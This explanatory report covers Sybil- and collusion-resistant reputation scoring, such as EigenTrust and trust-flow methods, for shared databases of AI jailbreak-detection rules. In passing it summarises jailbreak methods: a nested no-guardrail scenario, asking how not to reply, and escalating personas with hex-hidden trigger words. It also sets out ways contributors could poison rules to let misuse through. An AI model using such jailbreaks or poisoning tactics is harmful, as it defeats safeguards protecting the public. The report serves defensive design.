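# Reputation systems that resist fake identities and collusion, applied to shared databases of AI misuse-detection rules

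## What a shared misuse-rule database is and how contributors can corrupt it

A shared misuse-rule database is a collection of misuse-detection rules that several organisations contribute to and use. A misuse-detection rule, or rule, is a pattern, a classifier example or a test that flags a prompt or conversation with an AI model as misuse. Much of that misuse begins with a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. A contributor is any person, company or AI agent (a model that acts through software tools with little supervision) that submits rules or votes on them.

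Companies have reason to pool their misuse-detection rules because the same jailbreak can work on several companies' models. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the repair of software flaws, describes two such jailbreaks in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). Each worked on several services with almost the same wording. One led the model into an imagined scenario and from there into another in which it had no guardrails. The other asked the model how it should not reply to a request. A company that has seen such a prompt could share a rule for detecting it, so that the others don't have to discover it themselves.

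A shared database that accepts outside contributions needs a way to decide whose contributions count. One way is to use a reputation system, which scores contributors on their past conduct and uses the scores to weigh or filter their submissions. In *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing*, Wu and Konstantinidis (2025) define reputation as the collective perception of an entity's trustworthiness and observe that it usually grows slowly and suffers quickly. Distributed systems researchers have studied how to compute and manipulate such scores for more than twenty years.

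### What a contribution looks like

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, founded the 0Day Investigative Network, or 0DIN, in 2024. 0DIN pays outside researchers for jailbreaks and other flaws in AI models and sells the verified results as a subscription called the 0DIN Threat Feed.

Under 0DIN's *Bug Bounty Program QuickStart Guide*, a researcher submits evidence of a jailbreak, naming the affected models and the boundary it broke and including the prompts, the responses and any screenshots. The researcher also runs the jailbreak on five standard test requests to show how strong it is. Four ask for dangerous instructions (for two illegal drugs, a nerve agent and anthrax), and a response passes if it scores at least 70% for the specific content that real instructions would need. The fifth asks for the opening chapter of a Harry Potter novel and requires an 80% overlap with the original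 text. 0DIN has hardened some of the scoring against padding. In the fentanyl test, a response that only mentions names and lists generic laboratory items cannot reach the threshold.

The finished entry also gives subscribers a severity grade, a classification of the technique, sample prompts and responses, and test results with reproducibility scores. The scores matter because a jailbreak that works every time is a bigger problem than one that works once in fifty tries. Subscribers also get the rule itself, which 0DIN calls a signature and describes as a hybrid of keyword, semantic and language-model detection. Only customers can see the signatures, but the three methods are familiar. A keyword pattern matches strings of text. It takes almost no computation, but an attacker can evade it by respelling a word. A semantic match compares the meaning of a prompt with the meaning of known attacks,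 so it catches paraphrases, but also innocent prompts with similar meanings. A language model can process the whole prompt and assess its purpose, but this takes more computation per request.

One of the public entries is 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Escalating Persona Cookbook" Tactic*. The attack adds increasingly extreme role-play personas to text that looks like a technical handbook, and hides trigger words in hexadecimal. The entry lists 18 models from nine companies, rates the severity as low and credits an anonymous finder. 0DIN dates the disclosure to March 2025 and the publication to that November. In August 2026, 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* counted 92 public reports and 767 hidden ones. Non-subscribers cannot check the hidden reports, which make up about nine-tenths of the feed, so its reliability depends on 0DIN's own vetting.

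That vetting focuses mainly on the submission. Under its terms of October 2026, 0DIN tries to validate each report within two weeks. Opening an account requires an email address, a password, a country code and a name. Researchers must provide a government photo ID only if they want to be paid, and 0DIN has a financial reason to ask for it. For a low-severity flaw, the first person to report it receives the full bounty, the second receives half and the third a fifth, so one researcher who could pass for three would collect 170% of the bounty. However, a saboteur who doesn't want the money can skip the ID check and only has to get past the human reviewers.

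### Other schemes, and the missing contributor score

Several newer proposals would let more organisations contribute. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (4 August 2026) presents a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), written by members of an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance, including NVIDIA, Cisco and Red Hat. Organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and SAFE could publish reusable tests, machine-readable policies and detection rules under a neutral governing body. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the alliance has more than 120 member organisations, and the draft invites AI developers, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part. Not every incident will yield a rule. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group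 Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs supports the plan but points out that failures of AI agents are often behavioural, with "no signature to match and no fix to deploy".

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 existing channels for reporting AI flaws, consulted 49 experts, and built a reporting tool with a single form whose output a reporter can send to many developers and databases at once. They made contact details optional to avoid deterring people who fear retaliation, and reporters don't have to prove their identity to produce a report. They acknowledge that anonymity makes claims harder to verify, and that people could abuse the dissemination mechanism if it lacked proper access controls. Security researchers they consulted warned that near-identical reports could flood the system, and suggested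 filtering reports by similarity of meaning. At the launch in July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, described a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. One route sends reports to CERT/CC, where experts review each one before arranging any disclosure, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*.

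*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) gives the most complete design for a central institution. It proposes an independent clearinghouse that would accept jailbreaks all year round, grade them against a common rubric, notify every affected developer under a time-limited embargo, and pay and credit the finders. The clearinghouse would also host shared datasets for training classifiers, which makes it a rule database as this report uses the term. Submitters would have to pass a know-your-customer check like those banks use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already brokered an information-sharing agreement among its member developers.

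None of these four publishes a method for scoring contributors. The clearinghouse's rubric grades jailbreaks, FLARE-AI's form collects details about the flaw, and the SAFE announcement doesn't mention contributor scoring. 0DIN comes closest, with a *Leaderboard* that ranks researchers by number of submissions and by a "quality ratio". The most prolific researcher has sent in 157 submissions, with a ratio of 72%, while the tenth-best ratio is 25%. 0DIN does not define the ratio there, and its terms state only that researchers with a "proven track record" may receive access to additional features. It is unclear whether a good record earns a lighter review.

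This may do no harm for now. If competent people examine every submission by hand, the submitter's record matters less than the submission. But when there are too many submissions for that, reviewers must choose what to read first, what to accept without close checking and whose objections to believe. They are then using a reputation system, even if nobody has written it down.

### Two ways a bad rule does harm

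A bad rule can block harmless users or let real misuse through. A harmless request that a rule flags as misuse is a false positive, and because misuse is rare, even a low false-positive rate can block far more harmless requests than real attempts. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 100 are attempts at misuse. A rule that catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of everything else will stop about 10,000 harmless requests, more than a hundred for each attempt it catches. Any classifier can reach a high block rate "by being paranoid", as 0DIN says in advertising its own blocking classifier, SusFactor.

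The standard tests that 0DIN gives its researchers establish that the attack works. They do not measure how many ordinary users, such as nurses, chemistry students and novelists, the resulting signature would block. Measuring that requires a large sample of ordinary traffic.

Missed misuse can come from a rule so narrow that it catches only the exact prompt in the report, so subscribers wrongly believe they have blocked the attack. A contributor can also cause it on purpose, by supplying training examples that label an attack as harmless or by inventing complaints about false positives to get a good rule removed. Someone who sells jailbreaks has a motive to do this. Missed misuse is also less likely to be reported than wrongful blocking, because some blocked users complain, while a person whose jailbreak still works keeps quiet.

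Both harms grow when the rules are used in training. 0DIN retrains SusFactor on the jailbreaks in its feed, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. This helps if the examples are sound, but a few bad ones may be enough to distort how the system treats a whole class of requests. The operator cannot undo that damage by deleting an entry from the database.

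### How contributors attack a reputation system

In a *Sybil attack*, one party gains influence by posing as many contributors. It might open thirty accounts, submit a rule from one and approve it from the other twenty-nine. In *collusion*, which looks much the same from outside, distinct contributors coordinate their ratings or submissions to mislead the system. A passport check exposes the thirty fake accounts but doesn't stop thirty real people from colluding.

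*Bad-mouthing* means filing false complaints to damage a competitor or an honest contributor. In a rule database, the complaint would most naturally be that someone else's rule blocks harmless users, which is hard to refute without access to the complaining company's traffic. 0DIN's terms bar employees from reporting flaws in their own company's products, but not in a rival's. Allowing rivals to report flaws is sensible for a bounty programme, because they are motivated to find them and the staff can rerun the attack. It would be riskier in a system that accepted such reports without checking them.

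*Whitewashing* means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. It is as easy as getting a new identity, which may take only an email address. A system can discourage whitewashing by giving newcomers almost no influence, but this also restricts honest newcomers, including one who has just found a serious jailbreak.

A patient attacker can also build a good record and then exploit the trust it earns. The attacker submits sound rules for a year, earns a lighter review, and uses it to slip in one bad rule at a moment that matters. This ruins the attacker's score only if somebody notices, and a rule that misses misuse may go unnoticed for a long time. Attackers can also combine methods. For example, an attacker with ten identities can use one to submit the bad rule and three to bad-mouth whoever objects, while keeping the other six in reserve.

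### Why fake identities are so hard to exclude

The Sybil attack gets its name from *The Sybil Attack*, a short 2002 paper by Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft. The paper proves that without a logically central authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different party, Sybil attacks are always possible except under extreme assumptions about resources and coordination.

Douceur separates entities, the real parties on a network, from identities, the names under which they appear. His model deliberately favors the defender by assuming that every message arrives within a bounded time, nobody can jam the network, and public-key cryptography prevents anyone from stealing another's identity. A participant deciding whether to accept an identity can draw on a trusted agency, its own tests, and the word of others.

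On its own, the database can test whether two identities are separate only by asking them to do something that a single entity could not do alone, such as answering within the same short interval, storing a large amount of unique data, or each solving a computational puzzle. Douceur shows that an entity with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can still pass as ρ participants (rounded down). He also shows that unless the tests run simultaneously, an attacker can pass one, reuse the same resources to pass the next under a new name, and repeat this indefinitely.

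Fake identities can also get in when existing participants vouch for newcomers. Suppose a newcomer needs q accepted identities to vouch for it. If q entities are dishonest, or a smaller group has enough resources to pass for q, they can vouch for unlimited fake identities. Even one attacker with minimal resources can gain several identities if the honest participants do not test newcomers at the same time. The attacker divides the honest participants into groups of q and presents a different identity to each group. With 60 honest participants and q = 3, the attacker obtains 20 identities.

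Douceur summarises the cost as a division. If a system can tolerate a fraction φ of dishonest identities, and each dishonest entity can present g of them, then it can tolerate only a fraction φ/g of dishonest entities. With φ at one third and g at ten, that is one in thirty. (A direct count is slightly kinder, since the counterfeits also enlarge the total: one attacker with ten identities among 20 honest contributors holds a third of the 30 identities.)

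Without an authority, a system could escape these results only if all participants had nearly identical resources, tested all identities at the same moment, and required more vouchers than there were dishonest parties. Douceur considers this unattainable in a large distributed system. The first condition looks especially unrealistic for a rule database, whose contributors may range from a student with a laptop to a company with several data centres.

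The practical response has been to bring the authority back. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that trusted certification was the most commonly cited solution, and the only one with the potential to eliminate the attack completely, provided that the authority gives each entity exactly one identity. 0DIN's photo ID and the clearinghouse's know-your-customer check are certification of this kind. A closed pool of a dozen AI developers bound by contract also has it, so the theorem matters most for databases that are open to anyone. But certification counts people or companies, while a vote needs to count independent interests. A company with a thousand employees could register a thousand voters with genuine passports, all acting in the company's interest.

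### The honest majority

Once the operator has some control over fake identities, honest contributors can usually deal with dishonest ones by outvoting them. This relies on the honest-majority assumption that more than a stated share of contributors, votes or stake is honest. Stake is money or tokens that a voter deposits and may lose for a vote judged wrong. The required share depends on how the contributors reach their decision.

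When a trusted operator counts the votes, a simple majority is enough. If f of the n voters are dishonest and the honest ones are always right, the result is right as long as n is at least 2f + 1. With nine voters, the result is still right if four are dishonest.

Matters are worse where nobody counts centrally. Suppose that several rival developers each keep a copy of the database and must agree, by exchanging messages, on which rules belong in it. A dishonest member can tell one colleague that it accepts a rule and another that it rejects it. Computer scientists call such arbitrary misbehaviour a Byzantine fault, and the standard bound is that n participants can tolerate f dishonest ones only if n is at least 3f + 1. The reasoning goes as follows when messages may arrive late. Nobody can tell a slow participant from a silent saboteur, so each must be ready to decide after hearing from n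 − f of them. The f who have not answered may all be honest and slow, in which case all f dishonest ones are among those who did answer. The honest answers, n − 2f of them, must outnumber the f dishonest ones, so n must exceed 3f. Nine participants can therefore absorb only two dishonest ones, and a third requires ten participants. (With signed messages and guaranteed delivery times, designers can do better.)

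The Byzantine bound secures agreement, which is a different thing from being right. Honest participants who all misjudge a rule will agree on it perfectly well. For accuracy, the relevant calculation is an older one about juries. Let nine reviewers vote on whether a rule is sound, each of them right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right whenever five or more are right:

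$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, 0.8^{k}\, 0.2^{\,9-k} \approx 0.98$$

Voting is attractive because nine mediocre reviewers are together as accurate as one very good one. This depends on the reviewers being honest. If some of the nine always vote for the wrong answer, their combined accuracy falls quickly, even if the rest remain 80% accurate.

| Dishonest reviewers among the nine | Chance that the majority is right |
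|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 1 | 94% |
| 2 | 85% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 4 | 33% |

In the last row, five of the nine reviewers are honest, yet the vote is wrong two-thirds of the time. An honest majority ensures a correct vote only if the honest reviewers never make mistakes.

The figure depends just as much on the reviewers being independent. If the nine are honest but always judge alike, they amount to one reviewer and are right 80% of the time. Partial dependence is more likely. Suppose all nine share a blind spot that makes them misjudge one rule in ten. On the other rules, each is right eight times in nine, independently. Each reviewer is still right 80% of the time overall, so no test of individual accuracy would reveal a difference. But the majority is now right only about 90% of the time, so its error rate rises from 2% to about 10%, and adding another hundred reviewers with the same blind spot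 would not help. Copies of one AI model are obvious candidates for such correlated errors, which are mistakes that contributors make together because they share a cause.

Shared sources have the same effect. AVID, a public database of AI failures, lists a jailbreak that asks a model to fill in the missing parts of a table of chemicals. The test scores in that entry (AVID, 2026) come from 0DIN, whose database also lists the jailbreak, so the two entries share one set of measurements.

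## EigenTrust: scoring contributors by the trust of others

A database can weight each reviewer's vote by how much the other contributors trust that reviewer, instead of counting every vote equally. The best-known method is EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina of Stanford University presented in 2003 in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. It adapts PageRank, Google's method of ranking a web page by the pages that link to it.

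EigenTrust was designed to counter fake files in file-sharing networks such as Gnutella. In these networks, users' computers, or peers, downloaded files directly from one another, and no central authority checked the contents. Malicious peers answered almost any search with a decoy that didn't work or that they had tampered with. Such a peer could keep producing decoys, so Kamvar and colleagues tried to identify the peers that supplied the decoys rather than the decoys themselves. The same argument applies to a rule database if contributors can generate bad rules faster than the staff can review them.

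### From ratings to scores

Each peer i keeps a local score for every peer j from which it has downloaded. The score is the number of satisfactory downloads minus the number of unsatisfactory ones:

$$s_{ij} = \text{sat}(i,j) - \text{unsat}(i,j)$$

In a rule database, i would be a contributor that runs other contributors' rules on its own traffic. A rule would count as satisfactory if it caught real misuse without blocking many harmless requests. Suppose i is a company that has tried rules from three contributors. Ten of A's rules worked and two failed, three of B's worked and one failed, and one of C's worked and four failed. The local scores, successes minus failures, are 8 for A, 2 for B and −3 for C.

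EigenTrust then sets negative scores to zero and divides the others by their sum:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(s_{ij},0)}{\sum_k \max(s_{ik},0)}$$

A now has 0.8 of the company's trust, B has 0.2 and C has none. Every contributor has one unit of trust to give away, so a malicious one cannot gain influence by giving its allies very high scores. The step also loses information, because C's bad record now looks the same as no record, and a company that finds everyone mediocre gives out as much trust as one that finds everyone excellent.

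The company cannot judge a contributor whose rules it has never run, but it can ask the contributors it trusts and weight their answers by its trust in them. It can then ask the contributors whom those contributors trust, and so on. After enough rounds the answer no longer depends on who asked, and each contributor has one global score. The full calculation repeats this step:

$$\mathbf{t}^{(k+1)} = (1-a)\,C^{\mathsf T}\,\mathbf{t}^{(k)} + a\,\mathbf{p}$$

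Here **t** lists the global scores, which add up to 1, and C is the table of the values c<sub>ij</sub>. Multiplying by the transposed table passes each contributor's score on to the contributors it trusts. The list **p** represents the *pre-trusted set*, the contributors whom the operator trusts from the start and from whom trust spreads to others. If there are four, each has a value of 1/4 in **p** and everyone else has 0. In each round, contributors pass on a share 1 − a of their scores, and the remaining share a goes to the pre-trusted set. A contributor that trusts nobody is treated as trusting the pre-trusted set.

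A contributor's score can also be pictured as the share of time a random walker spends at that contributor. At each step, the walker jumps back to the pre-trusted set with probability a, and otherwise moves to a contributor chosen at random in proportion to trust. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

In EigenTrust, a peer that supplies good files gets a high score, and the same score gives more weight to its ratings of other peers. Kamvar and colleagues justify this by assuming that peers who are honest about their files are probably honest in their ratings too.

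Who gives a rating matters only if nobody else can check it. In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, Xia and Wang (2026) study how to choose among AI agents for a task. They point out that if a program verifies each result, the record is equally reliable no matter who passes it on, and that methods like EigenTrust become relevant again for subjective ratings and reports between organisations. A rule database has both kinds of evidence, since outsiders can rerun a jailbreak but cannot check a company's count of false positives.

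### What the simulations found

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on a simulated network with about 60 honest peers, three of them pre-trusted, and varying numbers of malicious ones. Honest peers supplied a fake file by mistake in 5% of downloads. Peers chose each download source with probability proportional to its global score, except that 10% of downloads came from peers with a score of zero, so that newcomers could earn a reputation.

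The simplest attackers always sent fake files and did not know one another. Stronger attackers formed a ring in which each gave all its trust to the next. With 40% of the peers in such a ring, about 87% of downloads were fake when peers chose their sources at random, compared with about 10% when they used EigenTrust. The reduction persisted even when 70% of the peers were malicious. Without pre-trusted peers, however, the ring greatly raised its members' scores.

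Attackers did better by sending some good files as camouflage. With 20 malicious peers among 73, the share of fake downloads peaked at 28%, when the attackers sent good files half the time. In the most efficient attack, "spies" sent only good files and gave all their trust to partners who sent only fakes. The spies' record stayed clean, so they could support their partners indefinitely. By uploading 500 good files, the group caused about 5,000 fake downloads, twice as many as the camouflaged attackers caused with the same number of good uploads. In a rule database, a spy would be a contributor who writes sound rules and vouches for an accomplice's bad ones.

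The paper describes two further attacks without simulating them. In the first, a Sybil attacker fills the 10% reserved for newcomers with thousands of identities, each of which sends one fake file and disappears. This also crowds out honest newcomers. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making each new user solve a puzzle that computers cannot, such as reading text in an image, but this is little protection now that AI models read images well. In the second, an attacker sends a virus once in every hundred requests and the correct file otherwise. EigenTrust does not address this attack, which Kamvar and colleagues considered a minor problem because people mostly shared music and films. It is a serious problem for a rule database, because a contributor with 99 good rules and one that lets through requests for nerve agents has a local score of 98 even if somebody notices the bad rule.

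The good result at 70% malicious peers also assumes that somebody computes the scores correctly. File-sharing networks had no central server, so in the published design several peers calculate each score and settle disagreements by majority vote. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that a ring with more than 40% of the network could corrupt this vote. A rule database can avoid the problem if a trusted operator computes the scores. EigenTrust then needs an honest pre-trusted set and honest contributors who give very little trust to dishonest ones, but it doesn't need an honest majority of contributors.

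### How a small leak grows

An example with four contributors shows how much "very little" is. P is pre-trusted, H is honest, and M1 and M2 are attackers. P has tried everyone's rules and gives 90% of its trust to H and 10% to M1, which has submitted a few good rules. H trusts only P, and M1 and M2 trust only each other. Let a = 0.2.

| | P | H | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
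| After one round | 0.200 | 0.720 | 0.080 | 0 |
| After two rounds | 0.776 | 0.144 | 0.016 | 0.064 |
| Final scores | 0.472 | 0.340 | 0.105 | 0.084 |

M1 and M2 end up with 19% of all trust, although the only honest contributor who trusted either of them gave M1 just 10%. To see why, let R be the ring's total score, L the trust that outsiders give it, and p<sub>R</sub> its share of the pre-trusted list. In each round the ring receives a share 1 − a of L, keeps the same share of its own score because its members trust nobody else, and receives a share a of p<sub>R</sub>. The scores settle when

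$$R = (1-a)(L+R) + a\,p_R, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R = \frac{1-a}{a}\,L + p_R$$

With a = 0.2, a closed ring multiplies incoming trust by four. Here the incoming trust L is a tenth of P's score, or 0.047, so the ring scores 0.19. If P had given M1 no trust, the ring would have scored zero.

M2 only returns the trust that M1 sends it. If M1 had no partner and rated nobody, its score would be 0.044, so a single fake account more than doubles it. Adding more accounts would leave the ring's total at 19%, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of accounts in the ring.

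The operator can weaken the ring by raising a. At a = 0.1 the multiplier is 9 and the ring gets 33% of all trust, while at a = 0.5 the multiplier is 1 and the ring gets 6%. But a high value also limits how far honest trust spreads, so the scores reflect little beyond the pre-trusted members' own ratings, and a good contributor they have not tried gets hardly any credit.

An operator who would rather not choose whom to pre-trust might spread **p** evenly over all identities, as the original PageRank does with web pages. If 80 of 100 identities belong to a Sybil attacker, p<sub>R</sub> is then 0.8, and the ring holds 80% of all trust even if no honest contributor has ever trusted it, and more if any have. The protection against fake identities therefore comes entirely from the pre-trusted set, because the rest of the algebra only spreads the trust that the set puts in.

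Such a crowd is realistic. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains and publishing feedback on them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) flagged between 59% and 91% of ERC-8004 reviewers as Sybils, depending on the blockchain, because their accounts shared a source of funds. Removing their feedback left many agents with none.

### A test on a real network

Lian, Zhang and colleagues ran EigenTrust on a month of complete logs from Maze, a Chinese file-sharing network with more than 161,000 active users (*An Empirical Study of Collusion Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System*, 2007). Maze awarded points for uploads, and some users earned them by repeatedly sending the same files to friends or to accounts they had apparently created for the purpose. One user sent a 3-gigabyte film image 29 times. The researchers could not prove intent, but they identified 14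 accounts whose traffic strongly suggested collusion. They chose ten well-known users they had met on the Maze forum as the pre-trusted set.

Many of the 14 got high scores. One, called Larry in the paper, had uploaded 29.7 gigabytes, 29 of them to suspected partners. He had also uploaded 734 kilobytes to Ted, a pre-trusted user. That one small transfer raised Larry's score about eightfold and moved him from rank 1,905 to rank 334.

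Ted had done nothing wrong. He was the network's biggest uploader but downloaded only 124 megabytes in the month, so Larry's 734 kilobytes earned 0.6% of all the trust Ted had to give. Normalisation gives a rater who downloads little as much trust to hand out as one who downloads a lot. In a rule database, a contributor seeking trust would therefore gain most by impressing the pre-trusted contributor that tries the fewest rules.

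EigenTrust also gave low scores to some honest users. One was at a university whose members shared files mainly among themselves. They downloaded 5.6 terabytes from outside but sent out only 172 gigabytes, so they earned little trust from outsiders and all scored low. An honest community that keeps to itself produces the same pattern of trust as a colluding ring. Companies whose models serve speakers of one language could face the same problem if they mostly use one another's rules and no pre-trusted contributor has enough traffic in that language to test those rules.

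Part of the trouble was that Maze's logs recorded how much a user had downloaded but not whether the files were good, so Lian and colleagues had to use download volume as the measure of trust. Measuring quality helps. In a simulation in *Internet 3.0* (2025), a ranking that took competence into account gave a colluding group of five to ten AI agents much less weight than a ranking based on usage alone did. Measuring quality would not have stopped Larry, however, if his 734-kilobyte file was good.

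### Criticisms and repairs

Donato, Paniccia and colleagues (2007), in *New Metrics for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, repeated the spy attack and found that EigenTrust performs badly against it. They simulated 100 good peers, five pre-trusted ones and a growing number of spies and partners. To fix this, they added two scores. A peer's "badness" is the sum of the negative ratings it has received, weighted by the raters' trust. Its "dishonesty" is the sum of the badness of the peers it has vouched for. A spy never sends a fake file, so its badness is zero, but its dishonesty is high because it vouches for its partners.

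| Spies and partners, share of peers | Fake downloads, EigenTrust alone | Fake downloads, with the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 3% |
| 10% | 23% | 3% |
| 25% | 39% | 3% |
| 50% | 56% | 2% |
| 70% | 60% | 2% |

The repair depends on the attackers lying in their ratings. When Donato and colleagues simulated attackers who sent fakes but rated others truthfully, up to 13% of downloads were still fake. The repair also penalises some good peers, although careful tuning kept the proportion below 3%. Donato and colleagues left the case of attackers who collude to discredit honest peers for future work. That case matters for a rule database because attackers can benefit from bad-mouthing others once negative ratings count. A false complaint by a well-trusted company would hurt both the contributor it named and everyone who had vouched for that contributor.

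In *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, Traupman (2007) goes further and calls EigenTrust's claimed resistance to collusion false. In a simulated market, users who formed a clique and gave each other top ratings all gained. Even one fake account raised an attacker's score measurably, and 50 fake accounts more than doubled it. The formula for the ring explains why the original simulations showed otherwise. A ring multiplies the trust its members get from honest peers, and Kamvar and colleagues' ring members got almost none because they sent only fake files. Traupman's attackers already had a reputation in the market to multiply.

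Traupman also objects that EigenTrust ignores most negative feedback. Scores grow with the number of good transactions, so a busy user with a fairly high failure rate can outrank a careful user with little experience. A prolific contributor of mediocre rules would also benefit from this. Traupman's Relative Rank corrects the problem by comparing each user with the best-scoring users who have received the same number of ratings, good and bad. A bad rating then raises the standard a user is compared against but not the user's own score. In a market where 95% of users were mostly honest, refusing to deal with anyone below a moderate threshold increased the share of successful transactions from 87% to 96%.

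A second repair, RAW, stops the random walker from visiting anyone twice before it jumps back to the start. Trust can no longer circulate between M1 and M2, and their combined share in the four-contributor example falls from 19% to about 8%. But if M1 sets up a long chain of accounts, each trusting only the next, the ring regains its 19%, split among many accounts. This does little harm if subscribers ignore everyone below a threshold, as Traupman intends, since each account scores too low to be useful. If the database instead adds up votes weighted by trust, splitting the 19% doesn't reduce the ring's influence.

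*Improving the Effectiveness of Eigentrust in Computing the Reputation of Social Agents* (Cotronei, Giuffrè and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to keep honest contributors' scores accurate when others collude. EigenTrust rewards pre-trusted members regardless of merit, which distorts everyone else's ranking. The new method instead looks for pairs who rate each other highly but get little trust from anyone else, and removes only the ratings between suspects. In a simulation of 1,000 agents, 10% of them colluding, honest agents' scores differed from what they would have been without colluders by 1.5% under EigenTrust and by about a thousandth of that under the new method.

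Pairs are a sensible target because Lian and colleagues found that larger colluding groups were rare in Maze. But attackers who know the definition of a colluding pair can avoid matching it, for example by forming a ring of three in which each member trusts only the next, so that no two members rate each other highly. The definition might well also fit two honest companies that have the same unusual customers.

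A single score also doesn't distinguish between subjects. Someone who is good at catching copyright evasion may know nothing about nerve agents. *TrustFlow* (2026) proposes spreading trust separately by topic, so that each AI agent has a list of scores instead of one. Most contributors will then have only a few ratings in each topic. The obvious remedy is to borrow evidence from related topics, but Xia and Wang show how an attacker can exploit this. In their test, an agent with a perfect record in one easy skill and no record in another was chosen for the second because of borrowed evidence, and the attack required only one fabricated task. The gap between the chosen agents' true ability and the best available rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 1. Refusing to borrow for anyone without direct evidence in the topic limits the attack, though an attacker can still put in the work to create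 some.

### Who could serve as the pre-trusted set

All of these repairs still require trusting somebody first. Traupman found that fake accounts created by a pre-trusted member scored nine times higher, on average, than those created by an ordinary user, and that creating them lowered the creator's own score by only about 5%. He calls this "an invitation for corruption". Kamvar and colleagues warn that no pre-trusted member must belong to a colluding ring, and suggest choosing very few, such as the designers of the network.

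A small set of pre-trusted members has its own risk. By the formula above, a ring that includes one of k equally weighted members holds at least 1/k of all trust, however badly it behaves. Suppose each candidate independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt. With three members, there is a 14% chance that at least one is corrupt, and each corrupt member brings its ring a third of all trust. With ten members, the chance rises to 40%, but each corrupt member brings only a tenth. The average loss is 5% of all trust in both cases, but the larger set makes losses smaller and more frequent, which seems preferable for rules about nerve agents.

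The operator's staff are the nearest equivalent to the network's designers. They can rerun every jailbreak, as 0DIN's reviewers already do, and they have no competing AI model to promote. But they have no customer traffic of their own to measure false positives on. They would also rate few rules if there were many submissions, which would make each of their ratings as valuable as Ted's. And if the operator sells the database, its staff have some reason to favour contributors who make it look large.

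Large AI developers have the traffic that the staff lack, so they can measure how often a rule fires and, with some effort, how often it is wrong. But they compete with many of the contributors they would be rating, and nobody outside can check a rating based on confidential conversations. A developer in the set could also pass trust to its contractors or subsidiaries without needing fake accounts. Smaller companies' scores would depend on how useful their rules were to the largest ones.

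An independent body, such as CERT/CC or the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, would have less to gain from a biased rating. Someone would have to pay for its reviewers and arrange access to realistic traffic. The reviewers would also know some languages and kinds of misuse better than others, and honest contributors in the areas they neglected would be in Wayne's position.

The operator could also let the set of pre-trusted peers change. Zhou and Hwang, who designed PowerTrust as a successor to EigenTrust, objected that pre-trusted peers may not remain trustworthy forever. PowerTrust relies on a few "power nodes", the participants with the best current reputations, and replaces them as reputations change. This removes members who visibly go bad, but a patient attacker could earn a place in the set by submitting good rules for a year. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*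 (2026) points out that both systems assume the participant behind an identity stays the same. An AI agent, however, can keep its name and score after its owner replaces its code.

Finally, each subscriber could choose its own pre-trusted set, so that a corrupt member would harm only the subscribers who had picked it. RAW makes this practical by storing separate scores for each possible starting member and averaging the scores for the members a user selects. But contributors would no longer have a common score that the operator could use to decide which rules to admit for everyone. A small company may also not know enough to choose well. Many would probably accept the operator's default, and an attacker would then need to corrupt only that set.

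## Limits on fake identities: trust-flow scores and the Anduin test on AI agents' payments

EigenTrust works only if somebody chooses a pre-trusted set, and a theorem from 2005 shows that no other formula could remove the need for such a choice. A reputation function turns the graph of who trusts whom into scores. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the shape of the graph, so that swapping two contributors' names swaps their scores. It is Sybil-proof if nobody can gain by adding fake identities. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) recounts Cheng and Friedman's proof that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof, but some asymmetric ones are.

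This is because an attacker can copy the graph. Suppose a database has 20 contributors and the attacker ranks last. The attacker registers 20 fake accounts and has them rate one another exactly as the real contributors do, so the graph now has two identical halves. If scores depend only on the graph's shape, the fake copy of the top contributor must get the same score as the original. The attacker has moved from last place to a tie for first without earning any new ratings from real contributors. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem that holds even if the attacker can add only one identity.

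Copying fails when the calculation starts from one particular party, such as the operator, because the attacker can copy the operator's account but the calculation won't start from the copy. This is why *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues) requires a trusted party to collect the votes. A starting point is necessary but not sufficient. EigenTrust has one, and M1 still gained from a fake partner in the four-contributor example.

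### Trust as a flow

One way to use a starting point is to treat each link of trust as a pipe with limited capacity. A contributor's score is then the maximum flow, the most trust that can travel from the starting point to that contributor through all the pipes together.

Say the operator trusts company A with 10 units and company B with 6. Both are honest, but A has given 2 units to one of an attacker's accounts and B has given 3 to another. These two links are *attack edges*, links of trust from an honest contributor to a dishonest one. The attacker has a thousand accounts that trust each other with a million units apiece, but any trust that reaches them from the operator must pass through the attack edges, so at most 2 + 3 = 5 units can arrive. The limit is still 5 even if the attacker owns 99% of all identities. The method needs an honest starting point and few attack edges that each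 carry little trust, but it doesn't need an honest majority.

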